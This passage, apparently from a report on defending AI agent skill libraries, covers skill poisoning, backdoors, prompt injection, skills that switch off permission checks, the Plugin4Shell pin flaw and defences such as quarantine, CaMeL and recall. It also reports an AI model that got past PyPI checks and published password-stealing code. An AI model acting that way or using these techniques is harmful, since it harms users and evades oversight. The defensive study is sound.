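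*MalSkills* reports that ClawHub combines VirusTotal's scanning with its own pipeline. According to VPNCentral's *Trail of Bits says AI skill scanners from ClawHub, Cisco, and skills.sh*, OpenClaw sends each skill's files to VirusTotal's Code Insight for analysis and shows the results in the skill's version history. ClawHub also uses a separate guard model to review skills. OpenClaw warned that scanning would not stop every malicious skill.

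The registry skills.sh uses scanners from the companies Gen, Socket and Snyk. These checks did not keep the altered Paperclip skills off the site. Skills Directory also says it runs security checks.

Security companies run their own large scans. Tencent's *We Scanned 50,000 Skills* (2026) describes an April scan of more than 50,000 ClawHub skills with AI-Infra-Guard, which found known malicious samples and newer, better-hidden attacks. VirusTotal's *How Some Malicious AI Skills Hide Instructions from Reviewers* (2026) analyzes 35,878 skills. Such scans can find campaigns that a single registry would miss, but the number of skills scanned does not show how many malicious ones went undetected.

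Some vendors now sell checks that sit between the registry and the agent. AIR's product examines skills, plugins and connections to outside tools for malicious instructions, excessive permissions and risky software dependencies, according to Townsend (2026), in *AI Agent Firewall Startup AIR Security Emerges From Stealth With $50 Million*. AIR also says in *Plugin4Shell* that a flaw in the agents themselves could let an attacker replace a trusted plugin in Claude Code, Codex, Copilot and Gemini, even when the user had pinned its version. The company says no marketplace can repair this flaw, so users have to update their agents.

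In October 2026, Cisco released Project Quarry, an open-source language for writing rules about sequences of agent actions rather than the contents of skills. *Cisco Open Sources Quarry to Catch AI Agent Attacks* (Townsend, 2026) explains that the rules are meant to detect attacks in which each action looks harmless alone. Such rules could in principle catch a skill like AIR's when the agent downloads and runs the new script, whatever the skill's files contained when they were scanned. But they would face the same base-rate problem as the scanners, because legitimate skills routinely download and run programs.

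## Auditing contributors and tracing where skills came from

Scanners check a skill's contents. An auditor also looks at who supplied it, how that contributor's earlier work turned out, and what evidence supports the skill. In federated learning, servers audit contributors by testing each update on trusted data, keeping a reputation for each contributor, or estimating the value of each one's work. Operators of skill libraries can use these methods too, and they can keep a much fuller history because a skill is a set of files that people can sign, compare and trace.

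### Testing each contribution

To test updates, a server needs examples that no contributor supplied. It applies each contributor's update separately to the current model and measures the accuracy on those examples. Suppose a hospital model classifies 90% of 1,000 trusted scans correctly. Accuracy is 90.6% with the first hospital's update, 90.3% with the second's, and 84% with the third's, so the server leaves out the third.

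This catches updates that make the model worse overall. It misses a backdoor if no trusted scan contains the trigger, and it can penalise a hospital whose rare cases don't appear among those scans.

The equivalent for a skill is to run an agent on the same tasks with and without it. SkillsBench, which Jiang and colleagues cite, compared curated and self-generated skills this way. Such tests take many runs. If an agent solves 40 of 100 tasks without a skill and 50 of 100 with it, the 10-point difference has a standard error of about 7 points, so the skill may have made no difference. Reducing the error to 2.5 points would take about 800 independent runs in each condition.

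Such a test also measures usefulness, and an attacker can write a useful skill. In Chen and colleagues' experiment, the agent did no worse on ordinary tasks with the poisoned spreadsheet skill than without it, so the skill's contributor would have lost no credit. The test has to record agent actions such as deleting files or contacting outside addresses, and count them against the skill.

A reputation carries results like these from one round to the next, so that the server can give less weight to clients with poor records. One simple rule is:

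**new reputation = 0.9 × old reputation + 0.1 × latest result**

The result is 1 for a good contribution and 0 for a harmful one. A client that starts at 0.5 and makes 20 good contributions reaches 0.94. If it then turns hostile, its reputation falls below 0.5 only after the sixth harmful contribution. A server that averages each update with a hundred others might withstand six harmful updates, but in a skill library a single harmful skill can be enough to cause damage. The library could set a contributor's reputation to zero after any confirmed harm, though this would also drive away honest people who had made one careless mistake.

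### Dividing credit and blame

Some contributions are worth something only in combination, so testing them one at a time gives the wrong answer. The Shapley value, which Lloyd Shapley proposed in 1953 for dividing the gains of a group, deals with this by imagining the contributors joining in every possible order:

**Shapley value = average, over all joining orders, of (value of the group just after the contributor joins − value just before)**

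The smallest nontrivial case has two skills, A and B, that are worth 0 alone and 1 together. Whichever skill joins first adds 0 and the other adds 1, so each averages 0.5 over the two possible orders.

Joint harm is split the same way. If a file-reading skill and a messaging skill are harmless alone but together cause a leak scored at −1, each receives −0.5. This split is fair, but it is a poor basis for assigning blame, because the scores would be the same whether both authors were honest or one had designed a skill to exploit the other.

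Leave-one-out takes less computation and measures how much value the group loses when one member leaves. Removing either A or B loses all the value, so each gets a credit of 1 and the credits add up to twice the real value. If two identical skills are each worth 1, removing either loses nothing, so both get 0. The Shapley value gives 0.5 each in both cases.

Copying can distort contributors' shares of the credit. If an attacker republishes an honest contributor's skill under nine accounts, each of the ten identical skills gets 0.1 of the credit, and the attacker collects 0.9 for someone else's work. An operator therefore has to group accounts controlled by the same person (Sybil identities) before calculating anyone's share.

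The exact calculation also becomes impractical quickly. It needs the value of every possible group, and each new contributor doubles the number of groups, because every existing group can now occur with or without the newcomer. At one minute per test:

| Contributors | Possible groups | Testing time |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 8 | 8 minutes |
| 10 | 1,024 | 17 hours |
| 20 | 1,048,576 | 2 years |
| 30 | 1,073,741,824 | About 2,000 years |

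An operator can instead sample some of the joining orders. With 20 contributors, 100 random orders take about 2,000 tests, or a day and a half. If each contributor adds between 0 and 1 to a group, the standard error of each estimate is at most 0.05. That may be precise enough to divide a reward, but it is too coarse to detect a skill that does harm once in a thousand tasks.

Real histories are even harder to audit. In FederatedSkill's production-planning tasks, Yang and colleagues traced the useful formula through three rounds. The Kimi client added a reference file about a different table layout between the Qwen client's first version of the formula and its general one. To measure the value of Kimi's file, an operator would have to rerun everything from the second round without it, because the later patches built on the merged library.

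### When the server can't see individual updates

Every method so far requires the server to examine each contribution separately, which secure aggregation prevents. In a simple version of secure aggregation, each pair of clients agrees on a secret number that one adds to its update and the other subtracts.

Suppose clients A, B and C have updates of 3, 5 and 4. A and B share the secret 10, A and C share 7, and B and C share 2.

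- A sends 3 + 10 + 7 = 20.
- B sends 5 − 10 + 2 = −3.
- C sends 4 − 7 − 2 = −5.

When the server adds these messages, the secrets cancel and it gets 12, the true total. It learns nothing useful about any single update from the separate messages. Real systems draw the secrets at random from a very large range and add steps to handle clients that drop out.

A server can recover some ability to audit by combining updates in groups. It could arrange 100 clients in a ten-by-ten grid and compute one total for each row and each column. If one client's update is harmful enough to spoil its group, the server can identify that client as the one in both the bad row and the bad column. But clients have less privacy, because each total mixes a client's update with only nine others instead of 99, and two harmful clients in different rows and columns would leave four suspects.

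Skill libraries mostly avoid this conflict by giving up privacy. An evolver has to read a patch to merge it, and adding secret numbers to a paragraph of instructions would make it useless. A library could use secure aggregation for clients' ratings of a skill, but it would see only the sum of the ratings and couldn't take the median, which is safer when some clients lie.

### What signatures, pins and logs prove

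Because skills are files, a library can use the methods that programmers already use to trace software.

A contributor signs a skill by using a private key to produce a short code from its files, which anyone with the matching public key can check. A user pins a skill by recording the fingerprint, or hash, of one exact version. Changing a single character changes the hash. A transparency log is a public list of released versions in which each entry depends on the earlier ones, so nobody can change earlier entries undetected once outsiders hold copies. In-toto, which Chen and colleagues cite as a model for software, adds a signed record of each production step, with hashes of its inputs and outputs.

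| Safeguard | What it proves | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Signature | The holder of a particular key approved these exact files | Who holds the key now, and whether the files are safe |
| Pinned version | The files match the ones that someone reviewed, if the agent checks | Anything the skill fetches from elsewhere |
| Transparency log | The publisher's key released this version, and everyone can see the same history | Whether anybody is watching |
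| In-toto-style record | Authorised parties carried out the required steps, and nobody altered the files in between | Whether the material that entered the first step was honest |

A valid publisher's name can be misleading. Trent (2026), in *When Your AI Coding Agent Becomes the Attack Vector*, summarises a break-in that the security company Mandiant reported in September 2026. The attacker stole access tokens from a software provider and then poisoned a package in the provider's own namespace, so anyone who checked only the publisher would have seen the right company.

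Systems that verify publishers can also fail. Trusted Publishing on npm, the main JavaScript package registry, lets a project's automated build service publish without a stored password that someone could steal. Adebayo (2026) reports in *npm Trusted Publishing flaw left 1,500 packages open to attackers* that a flaw in this feature exposed more than 1,500 packages with 10 million downloads.

A transparency log would help in both situations, but only after the fact, when the real owner could notice a version they hadn't released. Outsiders can use public history too. When AIR described how its test skill had reached a popular repository, Hoppe (2026), in *Anatomy of a Malicious AI Skill*, could check parts of the story because GitHub had kept the proposed change, the maintainers' review and the skill file.

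### Plugin4Shell: a pin that nobody checked

Red Hat (2026) warns that reinstalling a plugin (an add-on package that can contain skills) without a pinned version or content hash installs whatever the repository's main branch contains at that moment, which may differ from what was installed before. Marketplaces responded to attacks that exploit this by pinning each plugin to a reviewed commit, a snapshot of its code identified by a 40-character hash.

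Plugin4Shell, which AIR published on 17 September 2026, defeated this protection in Claude Code, Codex, GitHub Copilot and Gemini CLI. The agents requested the pinned snapshot but never verified that they had received it. Even if the reviewer and the marketplace had both done their jobs properly, an attacker who controlled a plugin's repository could supply other code, and the agent would still report a clean installation of the approved version.

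A single check fixes this, and the agent has to run it because the agent fetches the code itself. After downloading the plugin, the agent must identify which snapshot it received and stop if it isn't the pinned one.

Anthropic and OpenAI added the check in Claude Code 2.1.179 and Codex 0.146.0. The Next Web, reporting AIR's findings, said that as of 21 September Microsoft had released no fix for Copilot, and Google did not plan to fix Gemini CLI because it was retiring the product. AIR has a commercial interest, so its estimate that the flaw affected millions of agents deserves some caution, but the fixes from Anthropic and OpenAI are good evidence that the flaw was real.

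Automatic updates made the problem worse. Trent notes that Claude Code and Codex update plugins by default, so an attacker could have replaced an installed, harmless plugin without the user doing anything. But users who turn updates off miss security repairs. An agent that verifies each download can keep receiving updates, provided someone reviews every new version before the marketplace changes the pin.

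### A genuine skill built on hostile evidence

PoisonedEvolution would work even if the library's evolver signed each skill, the log were complete, every production step had a record, and every agent checked the hash. This is because the attacker only contributes misleading task records, and the authorised evolver writes the harmful instruction itself.

Chen and colleagues write, "Authentic provenance is not trustworthy provenance." An in-toto-style record would accurately show that the right evolver made the skill from the right pool of records. To find the attack, an auditor must be able to trace a sentence in the skill back to the evidence for it.

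Suppose three of 30 records include the step of deleting the source spreadsheet, and all three succeeded. In the other 27, the agent kept the file, and 20 succeeded. A log that lists only supporting records would show the step succeeding every time. Including the other records shows that agents usually succeed without it. Honest users rarely leave direct evidence against a planted step because they don't try it, so the log should count successes without the step as opposing evidence.

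The auditor also needs to know who contributed each record and which accounts seem related. Three supporting accounts may look independent at first and later turn out to belong to one person. If the log kept their identities, the operator can reapply the provenance-diversity gate with the corrected grouping.

The version of the evolver matters because models treat the same kind of evidence differently. When the planted behaviour was fetching software from an untrusted source, GPT-5.4 wrote it into the skill in 7 of 25 trials and DeepSeek-V3.2 in all 25. An auditor who reran the case with a different model, or with different instructions to the same one, could wrongly conclude that the records were harmless. Finally, the log should include the exact change, so that the auditor can see which words entered the skill and when, and test them separately.

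Even a complete log may not reveal the cause, because an evolver's explanation of why it made a change is only text generated by a language model. A better test is to rerun the evolver without some of the records, but the result depends on which records are removed. In Chen and colleagues' batches of 30, the attack's success rate was 20% with one planted record, 84% with two and 100% with three. An auditor who removed three planted records one at a time would therefore see the rate fall by only 16 points each time, and might clear all three.

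The Shapley value handles this better. If honest records alone never produce the behaviour, the first planted record adds 20 points, the second 64 and the third 16, whatever order they are added in, so each record's average contribution is about 33 points. But removing all the records from one group of related accounts at once is simpler, and if the instruction then disappears, the auditor has found where it came from.

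### What FederatedSkill's log contains

FederatedSkill already keeps a log of the evolver's decisions. In one round, three clients filled in templates for a Korean word processor. For the Qwen client, the evolver kept Qwen's own patch, which had a perfect reward of 1.0. It noted that Kimi's patch agreed with Qwen's, but it chose Qwen's 37 lines of instructions over Kimi's 85. It rejected the GLM-5 client's patch, which had failed with a reward of 0.66.

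| What an auditor needs | What FederatedSkill records |
|---|---|
| The exact change | The path of each file and the action taken, along with the patches themselves |
| The contributors | The client that supplied each file, but no check for related accounts |
| Supporting evidence | The reward and a one-sentence summary; the trajectories stay with the client |
| Opposing evidence | Rejected patches and comparisons with other clients, but no unsuccessful uses of a rule after its adoption |
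| The evolver's version | No entry in the published example of the log |

These records are enough to investigate an honest mistake, such as the faulty mapping file that Yang and colleagues traced to GLM-5. They are much less useful when a contributor lies, because the contributor can submit a perfect score and a convincing reason along with a poisoned skill.

Keeping more would take little storage. All the patches that three clients and the server exchanged over 20 task families totaled 3.49 megabytes, about the size of one photograph.

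### The cost to privacy and anonymity

The full trajectories that an auditor most wants to see also expose the most sensitive information. FederatedSkill's patches revealed only about 5% of the sensitive items in the full trajectories, and the merged updates sent back to clients revealed only one item. Yang and colleagues also planted six invented personal details, such as an employee number, in nine trajectories, and none of the resulting patches revealed any of them. Storing trajectories in a central archive would undo most of that protection.

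A library could leave the trajectories with the clients and store only their hashes. If a skill later caused harm, an auditor could ask to see a particular trajectory and check it against the stored hash. The client would need to add a long random number to each record before hashing it, or an outsider could guess the contents of short records and check the guesses against the hashes. A matching hash proves that nobody has changed the record since the client submitted the hash, but the client could still have invented the record. Some clients will have deleted their records or will refuse to show them, and the operator would have to treat the rules that depend on those records as unsupported.

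Tracing contributors also makes it harder to contribute anonymously. A hospital might want to share a useful skill without revealing which patients' paperwork it came from. One compromise is to give each contributor a stable pseudonym while a separate party holds their real identities and reveals them only in an investigation. This hides contributors' identities from other users, but someone who breaks into that party's records could still expose them.

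Collecting an email address or phone number reduces contributors' privacy and gives little assurance. Trent reports that in an incident Anthropic disclosed in July 2026, Claude Mythos 5 opened a real PyPI account despite the email and phone checks, acting on the mistaken assumption that it was in a simulation. The model published a package that stole passwords, and 15 real systems ran it before PyPI removed it about an hour later.

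### Reputations that attackers buy, steal or build

Attackers can build a good reputation by buying false reviews, which are cheap on some agent registries, or by publishing harmless skills first, as the attacker behind the Paperclip clones did. Counting only reviews from verified users, and giving more weight to long histories than to large numbers, would make both methods slower and more expensive.

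Stolen reputations are harder to deal with because the history is real. AIR reports that 925 skills already in use were open to a different kind of takeover, in which someone other than the maintainer gains control of a skill's repository. It reports 134,000 affected agents.

When an owner or signing key changes, a registry could treat the contributor as new and reset their reputation until someone has reviewed the next version. This would catch some takeovers, but it would have missed the TrojanPony attacker, who used a stolen token to alter a real developer's repositories without changing the account's owner. A good reputation should therefore at most move a contributor's new version up the review queue, and never exempt it from review.

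## Limiting and reversing damage after a skill is admitted

Some harmful skills will get past any screen. *MalSkills* found 262 in registries with security checks. An operator can still limit how far such a skill spreads and what it can do on each computer. If the library has kept good records, the operator can also recall it.

### Quarantine for skills that agents write

Wu and colleagues propose a library with two levels. Agents can search only the indexed level, where every entry carries the digital signature of a curator, a trusted person or team that reviews skills. New skills that agents write go to a quarantine level. If an agent copies harmful code from a planted skill into a new one, no later task can retrieve the copy, so its reproduction number is zero.

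Wu and colleagues prove that any agent's chance of retrieving an infected skill written by another agent is negligible, because that would require forging the curator's signature. This holds for every model and every kind of planted skill. The signature covers the whole record, and a log lists where each admitted entry is stored. If an agent copied a signed skill along with its signature, the search would ignore the copy because its location would not be in the log.

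The proof assumes that agents can't use the signing key or persuade the curator to sign their work. It also assumes that agents see library skills only through the search. An operator could easily break the second assumption by accident, for example by letting agents keep notes between sessions, since the notes might include code from a quarantined skill.

The guarantee doesn't cover the first compromise. If the curator signs a poisoned skill by mistake, agents can retrieve it, run it and copy it. Infection stays at the level that skill causes by itself until the curator withdraws it, and then the spread stops. Without a quarantine, Qwen3-Coder-Next's infection rate nearly doubled while the planted skills stayed in place. A quarantine should have held the rate near its starting level of 34.6%, which is still far too high for ordinary use.

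An agent can also run a skill it has just written before the skill reaches quarantine. Wu and colleagues saw this with a different defence, a filter that rejected suspicious new skills when the agent tried to save them. The filter kept every infected skill out of the library, but in 49 of 153 tasks the harmful code had already run and contacted the researchers' test server.

The main drawback of quarantine is slower learning. If agents' skills never leave quarantine, no agent benefits from what another has learned, which defeats the purpose of a system like SkillClaw. The curator can review quarantined skills and promote the good ones, but Wu and colleagues point out that the library's safety then depends on how often the curator is wrong. Reviewing also takes time. If agents write 150 skills a night and each review takes ten minutes, the curator needs 25 hours to review one night's skills.

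An imperfect review can still stop the spread. If the curator wrongly promotes 5% of infected skills, the reproduction number falls to 5% of its earlier value. Even Qwen's predicted figure of 7.33, which was far too high, would drop to 0.37, and the infection would die out. But this assumes that the curator's mistakes are independent. Agents copy the same harmful code, so a curator who misses it once will probably miss it every time. A curator who relied on the code scanner from Wu and colleagues' tests would have promoted 93% of the agents' infected skills after the attacker slightly changed the code, and the predicted reproduction number would have stayed near 6.8.

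### An instruction not to copy suspicious boilerplate

Wu and colleagues' other defence, which needs no curator, is a short security note in the agent's system prompt. They warn the agent that retrieved skills may contain boilerplate (standard code or comments) falsely labelled as mandatory, and instruct it not to copy such material and to write only the code the task needs.

Without the note, the six models wrote infected skills on 20.3% to 41.8% of tasks. With it, no model exceeded 1.8% in the main tests on either set of programming tasks, and none of the copied code contacted the test server. The highest rate in any test with the note was 6.7%, or one infected skill in 15 tasks. The note also cut infection to 0.7% or less inside OpenHands and Claude Code. By comparison, showing DeepSeek-V4-Pro three skills per task instead of five lowered its rate only from 41.8% to 30.7%.

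No model completed significantly fewer tasks with the note, and MiniMax-M2.7 completed 14.4 percentage points more when there was no attack, apparently because it wasted fewer steps on boilerplate. But with only 153 tasks in each condition, a real drop of five points could easily have gone undetected. The agents also copied harmless code less often, with DeepSeek's rate falling from 13.7% to 2.0%, which could also slow the spread of useful code.

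The researchers call the note "a soft, model-dependent control". Unlike a signature check, which gives the same result whichever model is running, the note works only if the model follows it. Its wording also matters. Shorter and reworded versions kept DeepSeek's infection rate at or below 0.7%, but two general warnings that left out the instruction not to copy reduced it only to about 30%. All six models followed the full note, but a new model might not. Agents also don't have the note unless someone adds it.

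Wu and colleagues also rewrote the planted skills in five ways to get around the note. With these versions, DeepSeek's infection rate was 6.5% to 34.6% without the note and at most 1.3% with it. They leave open how well the note would work against an attacker who had its exact text and tuned a skill against it. Since they have published that text, deployers should expect attackers to try this. The note probably protects less against careless code from honest contributors, because such code usually contains no suspicious claims about itself.

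Wu and colleagues recommend the note for libraries where nobody can review skills, and the quarantine for libraries with a trusted curator who can. Using both would be better, because the note prevents many of the harmful runs that happen before quarantine, and the quarantine contains copies from a model that ignores the note.

### Narrow permissions and sandboxes

Neither defence limits what a poisoned skill can do when an agent uses it directly. The skill typically runs with all of the user's permissions on the computer, as Liu and colleagues note in the audit of 98,380 skills.

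An operator can limit the damage from a poisoned skill by giving each skill only the permissions its job requires. A skill that turns invoices into a payment file needs to read one folder and write one file. If the agent's software blocks everything else, a poisoned version can't read saved passwords or send the invoices to a stranger. Someone still has to check the output, because the skill can put the wrong account number in the payment file it is allowed to write.

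The agent's software must enforce these limits somewhere skills can't change. In Liu and colleagues' audit, three malicious skills used a setting that turns off the agent's permission checks, and another told the agent not to ask the user anything. For the same reason, an operator should treat a skill's allowed-tools field as a request from its author, not as an approval.

A sandbox applies such limits to a running script by giving it an isolated set of files and little or no network access. This works well for scripts but can't contain a skill's written instructions, which enter the agent's context and can influence how it uses its other tools. This is a serious gap, since most of the harmful elements in the audit were in written instructions. The email skill that secretly copied every message to an outside address would have worked even if all its scripts had run in a sandbox, because the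 agent itself had permission to send email. A rule allowing the agent to email only recipients the user had named would have stopped it.

### Separating commands from data: CaMeL

*Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues, 2025) presents CaMeL, a system that enforces rules of this kind. It divides the work between two language models. Suppose a user asks an agent to find Bob's address in some meeting notes and send him a document. One model receives only this request and writes a short program to carry it out. The other model reads the notes and returns the address, but it has no tools and can't add steps. An instruction hidden in the notes to send the document to everyone therefore can't change the program.

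The notes could still contain a false address for Bob, so the software that runs the program records where each value came from and checks it against fixed rules before every action. A rule might block sending a private document to an address from an untrusted source, or require the user's approval.

On AgentDojo, a set of office, banking and travel tasks for testing agents, CaMeL completed 77% of tasks with its security guarantees, compared with 84% for an undefended system. CaMeL also used nearly three times as many tokens on a typical task. The operator has to write the rules, and strict rules can lead to frequent approval requests.

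CaMeL's division between commands and data is hard to apply to skills, because their purpose is to direct the agent. The agent can't follow a skill's procedure if the software treats the skill as data, but a poisoned skill can influence the program if the software treats it as a command. A reasonable compromise would be to accept a signed skill as a command and treat everything it reads or downloads as data. That would have protected the agent in the phishing example and stopped AIR's test skill from turning a changed web page into new instructions. A poisoned skill with a valid signature could still add steps to the program, but each step would have to follow the rules on where data may go.

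### Releasing a new skill in stages

SkillClaw sends an accepted revision to every agent the next morning. An operator can reduce the damage from a bad revision by sending it to a few agents first and releasing it to the rest only if nothing goes wrong.

Suppose a company has 1,000 agents that each use a skill ten times a week, and a new version of the skill causes harm in 5% of uses. Releasing it to all the agents would cause about 500 harmful uses in the first week. Releasing it to ten agents would cause about five, and there is a 99.4% chance that at least one would occur that week for someone to notice.

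Staged release is much weaker against a backdoor. If the harm appears in only one use in 1,000, the same trial has less than a 10% chance of triggering it. After 100 uses without harm, the operator can be 95% confident only that the true rate is below about 3%. Lowering that limit to 0.1% would take about 3,000 uses, or 30 weeks with ten agents.

These figures also hold only if someone recognises the harm. Users may notice a missing file but not a leaked one, so the trial has to record which files the skill changes and which addresses it contacts. The trial group should include different models and kinds of work, because a skill can be safe for one agent and harmful for another, as the mapping file in FederatedSkill was. Each new version has to go through the stages again, because an attacker can alter a skill after it is approved, as the Paperclip attacker did.

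A library can reverse a bad update quickly only if it keeps every earlier version of each skill and records which version each agent is using. The operator can then move agents back to the last good version without waiting for a repair. This doesn't undo what the bad version already did, such as sending out a password.

### Why removal from a registry isn't enough

When Liu and colleagues reported the 157 malicious skills from their audit, the registries removed 147 of them (93.6%) within 30 days and have since removed or delisted the other ten. This was a good response, but the skills had gone undetected for about three months, and removal mostly prevents new installations.

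The two registries in the audit mainly list skills from public code repositories, so removing a listing can leave the skill's folder online in its original repository. Removing the listing also doesn't delete installed copies or forks, such as the 413 that ThreatRoundup reports for TrojanPony, because the registry doesn't control users' computers or other people's repositories.

Older software catalogues have the same problem. Liu and colleagues cite a 2023 study of 4,669 malicious Python packages in which more than 72% remained on mirror servers (copies of the catalogue that other organisations run) after they were discovered. Attackers can also republish a removed skill under a new name or account, as *Exploring the Emerging Threats of the Agent Skill Ecosystem* found on ClawHub.

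Uninstalling a malicious skill may not end the harm. Guo and colleagues describe one that changed what the agent did at the start of each session. After the user ran the skill once, every later session downloaded and ran the attacker's code, even if the user never ran the skill again. Another skill included a script that rewrote the agent's prompt. In both cases, the user would have to restore the agent's settings as well as delete the skill.

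### Recalling a skill and everything derived from it

A company that runs its own library can recall bad skills better than a public registry can if it records which skills each new skill came from and which agents installed it. It can then recall a bad skill by lineage, following these records from the skill to its descendants and to the agents that installed any of them.

Suppose an attacker changes a spreadsheet skill called clean-sheet so that version 4 deletes the source file. The library's evolver merges the new step into another skill, monthly-report. An agent also reads clean-sheet and writes a new skill, merge-csv, with the same step. Both skills have different names and hashes from clean-sheet, so a blocklist containing only clean-sheet would miss them.

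| Skill | Where the deletion step came from | Agents that installed it | Correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| clean-sheet, version 4 | The attacker's change | 40 | Return to version 3 |
| monthly-report, version 2 | The evolver merged it from clean-sheet | 25 | Return to version 1 |
| merge-csv, version 1 | An agent copied it from clean-sheet | 15 | Remove |

When a user reports a missing file, the operator suspends clean-sheet version 4 and searches the log for every skill that lists it as a source. The operator finds monthly-report and merge-csv, suspends both, and repeats the search for each in case they have descendants. Sandbox tests then confirm that all three skills delete the source file.

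The installation records list 80 copies on 68 agents, because 12 agents have both clean-sheet and monthly-report. The operator sends all 68 agents a signed recall notice with the hashes of the three bad versions, since withdrawing only clean-sheet, even from every computer, would leave the deletion step on 40 agents. Each agent's software makes the correction and reports back. An agent that was switched off has to check for recall notices before it loads any skill.

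The operator also has to deal with the work the agents have already done. The task records show which files the 68 agents deleted, so the operator can restore them from backups. It must also stop the evolver from learning from those records, or the evolver may write the deletion step back into the library that night.

A lineage search will usually find some harmless skills, because an agent can read a harmful skill without copying from it. In Wu and colleagues' main test, DeepSeek read at least one planted skill on about 120 of 153 tasks but wrote infected skills on only 64. A recall that permanently deleted every skill written after such a reading would have removed about 56 harmless ones. It is better to suspend all the suspect skills at once, test them, and restore those that pass.

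If the lineage records are incomplete, the operator can search for similar text. Liu and colleagues found 26 identical lines in all 85 malicious skills from one attacker, so anyone who had one of those skills could have found the rest by searching for similar text. But another malicious skill in their audit was 98.3% identical to the legitimate skill it imitated, and a similarity search would have returned both. The operator can't use either method to find or remove copies on computers outside the company, so the owners of those computers would have to do it.

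Li treats provenance and rollback as part of a skill library's normal life cycle, along with operations such as merging, splitting and rewriting skills. Each of those operations can create a descendant of an existing skill. The library has to record the descendant's lineage when it is created, because reconstructing it after an attack would be much harder.

### Undoing a contribution to a trained model

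Federated unlearning is meant to remove one client's influence from a shared model. This is harder than recalling a skill, because the influence spreads through the model's weights and into later updates.

In a simple example, a model has a single number that starts at 0. In each round, honest clients move it halfway to the correct value of 10, so it reaches 8.75 after three rounds without an attacker. In a second run, an attacker adds 4 in the first round.

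| | After round 1 | After round 2 | After round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without the attacker | 5 | 7.5 | 8.75 |
| With the attacker | 9 | 9.5 | 9.75 |

To undo the attack, the server might subtract the attacker's 4 from the final 9.75, which gives 5.75. Without the attacker, the model would have reached 8.75, so the subtraction increases the error from 1 to 3. This happens because the honest clients made smaller changes in rounds 2 and 3 after the attacker had already moved the number towards 10.

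Retraining without the attacker removes its influence, but the remaining clients have to repeat their training. *FedEraser* (2021) describes a faster approximation in which the server saves clients' updates at regular intervals. To remove a client, the others train briefly on a corrected model to find a new direction for each saved update, and the server combines that direction with the length of the old update. In the paper's tests, this was about four times as fast as full retraining. However, the server has to store individual clients' updates, which secure aggregation is designed to hide.

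A recall is also easier to check than an unlearned model. An operator can confirm that an agent no longer has a file with a particular hash. To see what influence remains in a model, the operator has to test its behaviour, and those tests may not include a backdoor's trigger. However, full retraining removes the attacker's updates and everything that followed from them, even if nobody knows what the attacker changed, while recall by lineage removes only the recorded descendants.

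An operator can do something similar to full retraining by restoring a snapshot of the skill library from before the attack and rerunning the evolver on the later records, leaving out those from the attacker and from agents that used the bad skill. This takes more computing time than a recall and may lose some useful revisions, but it doesn't depend on finding every harmful sentence.

Some systems also train skills into a model's weights, a step that Li calls distillation. If a system distils a skill before anyone discovers that it is poisoned, deleting the skill's file leaves the trained behaviour in place. The operator can still use the lineage records to identify which model the skill went into, but then has to retrain that model or apply unlearning to it.
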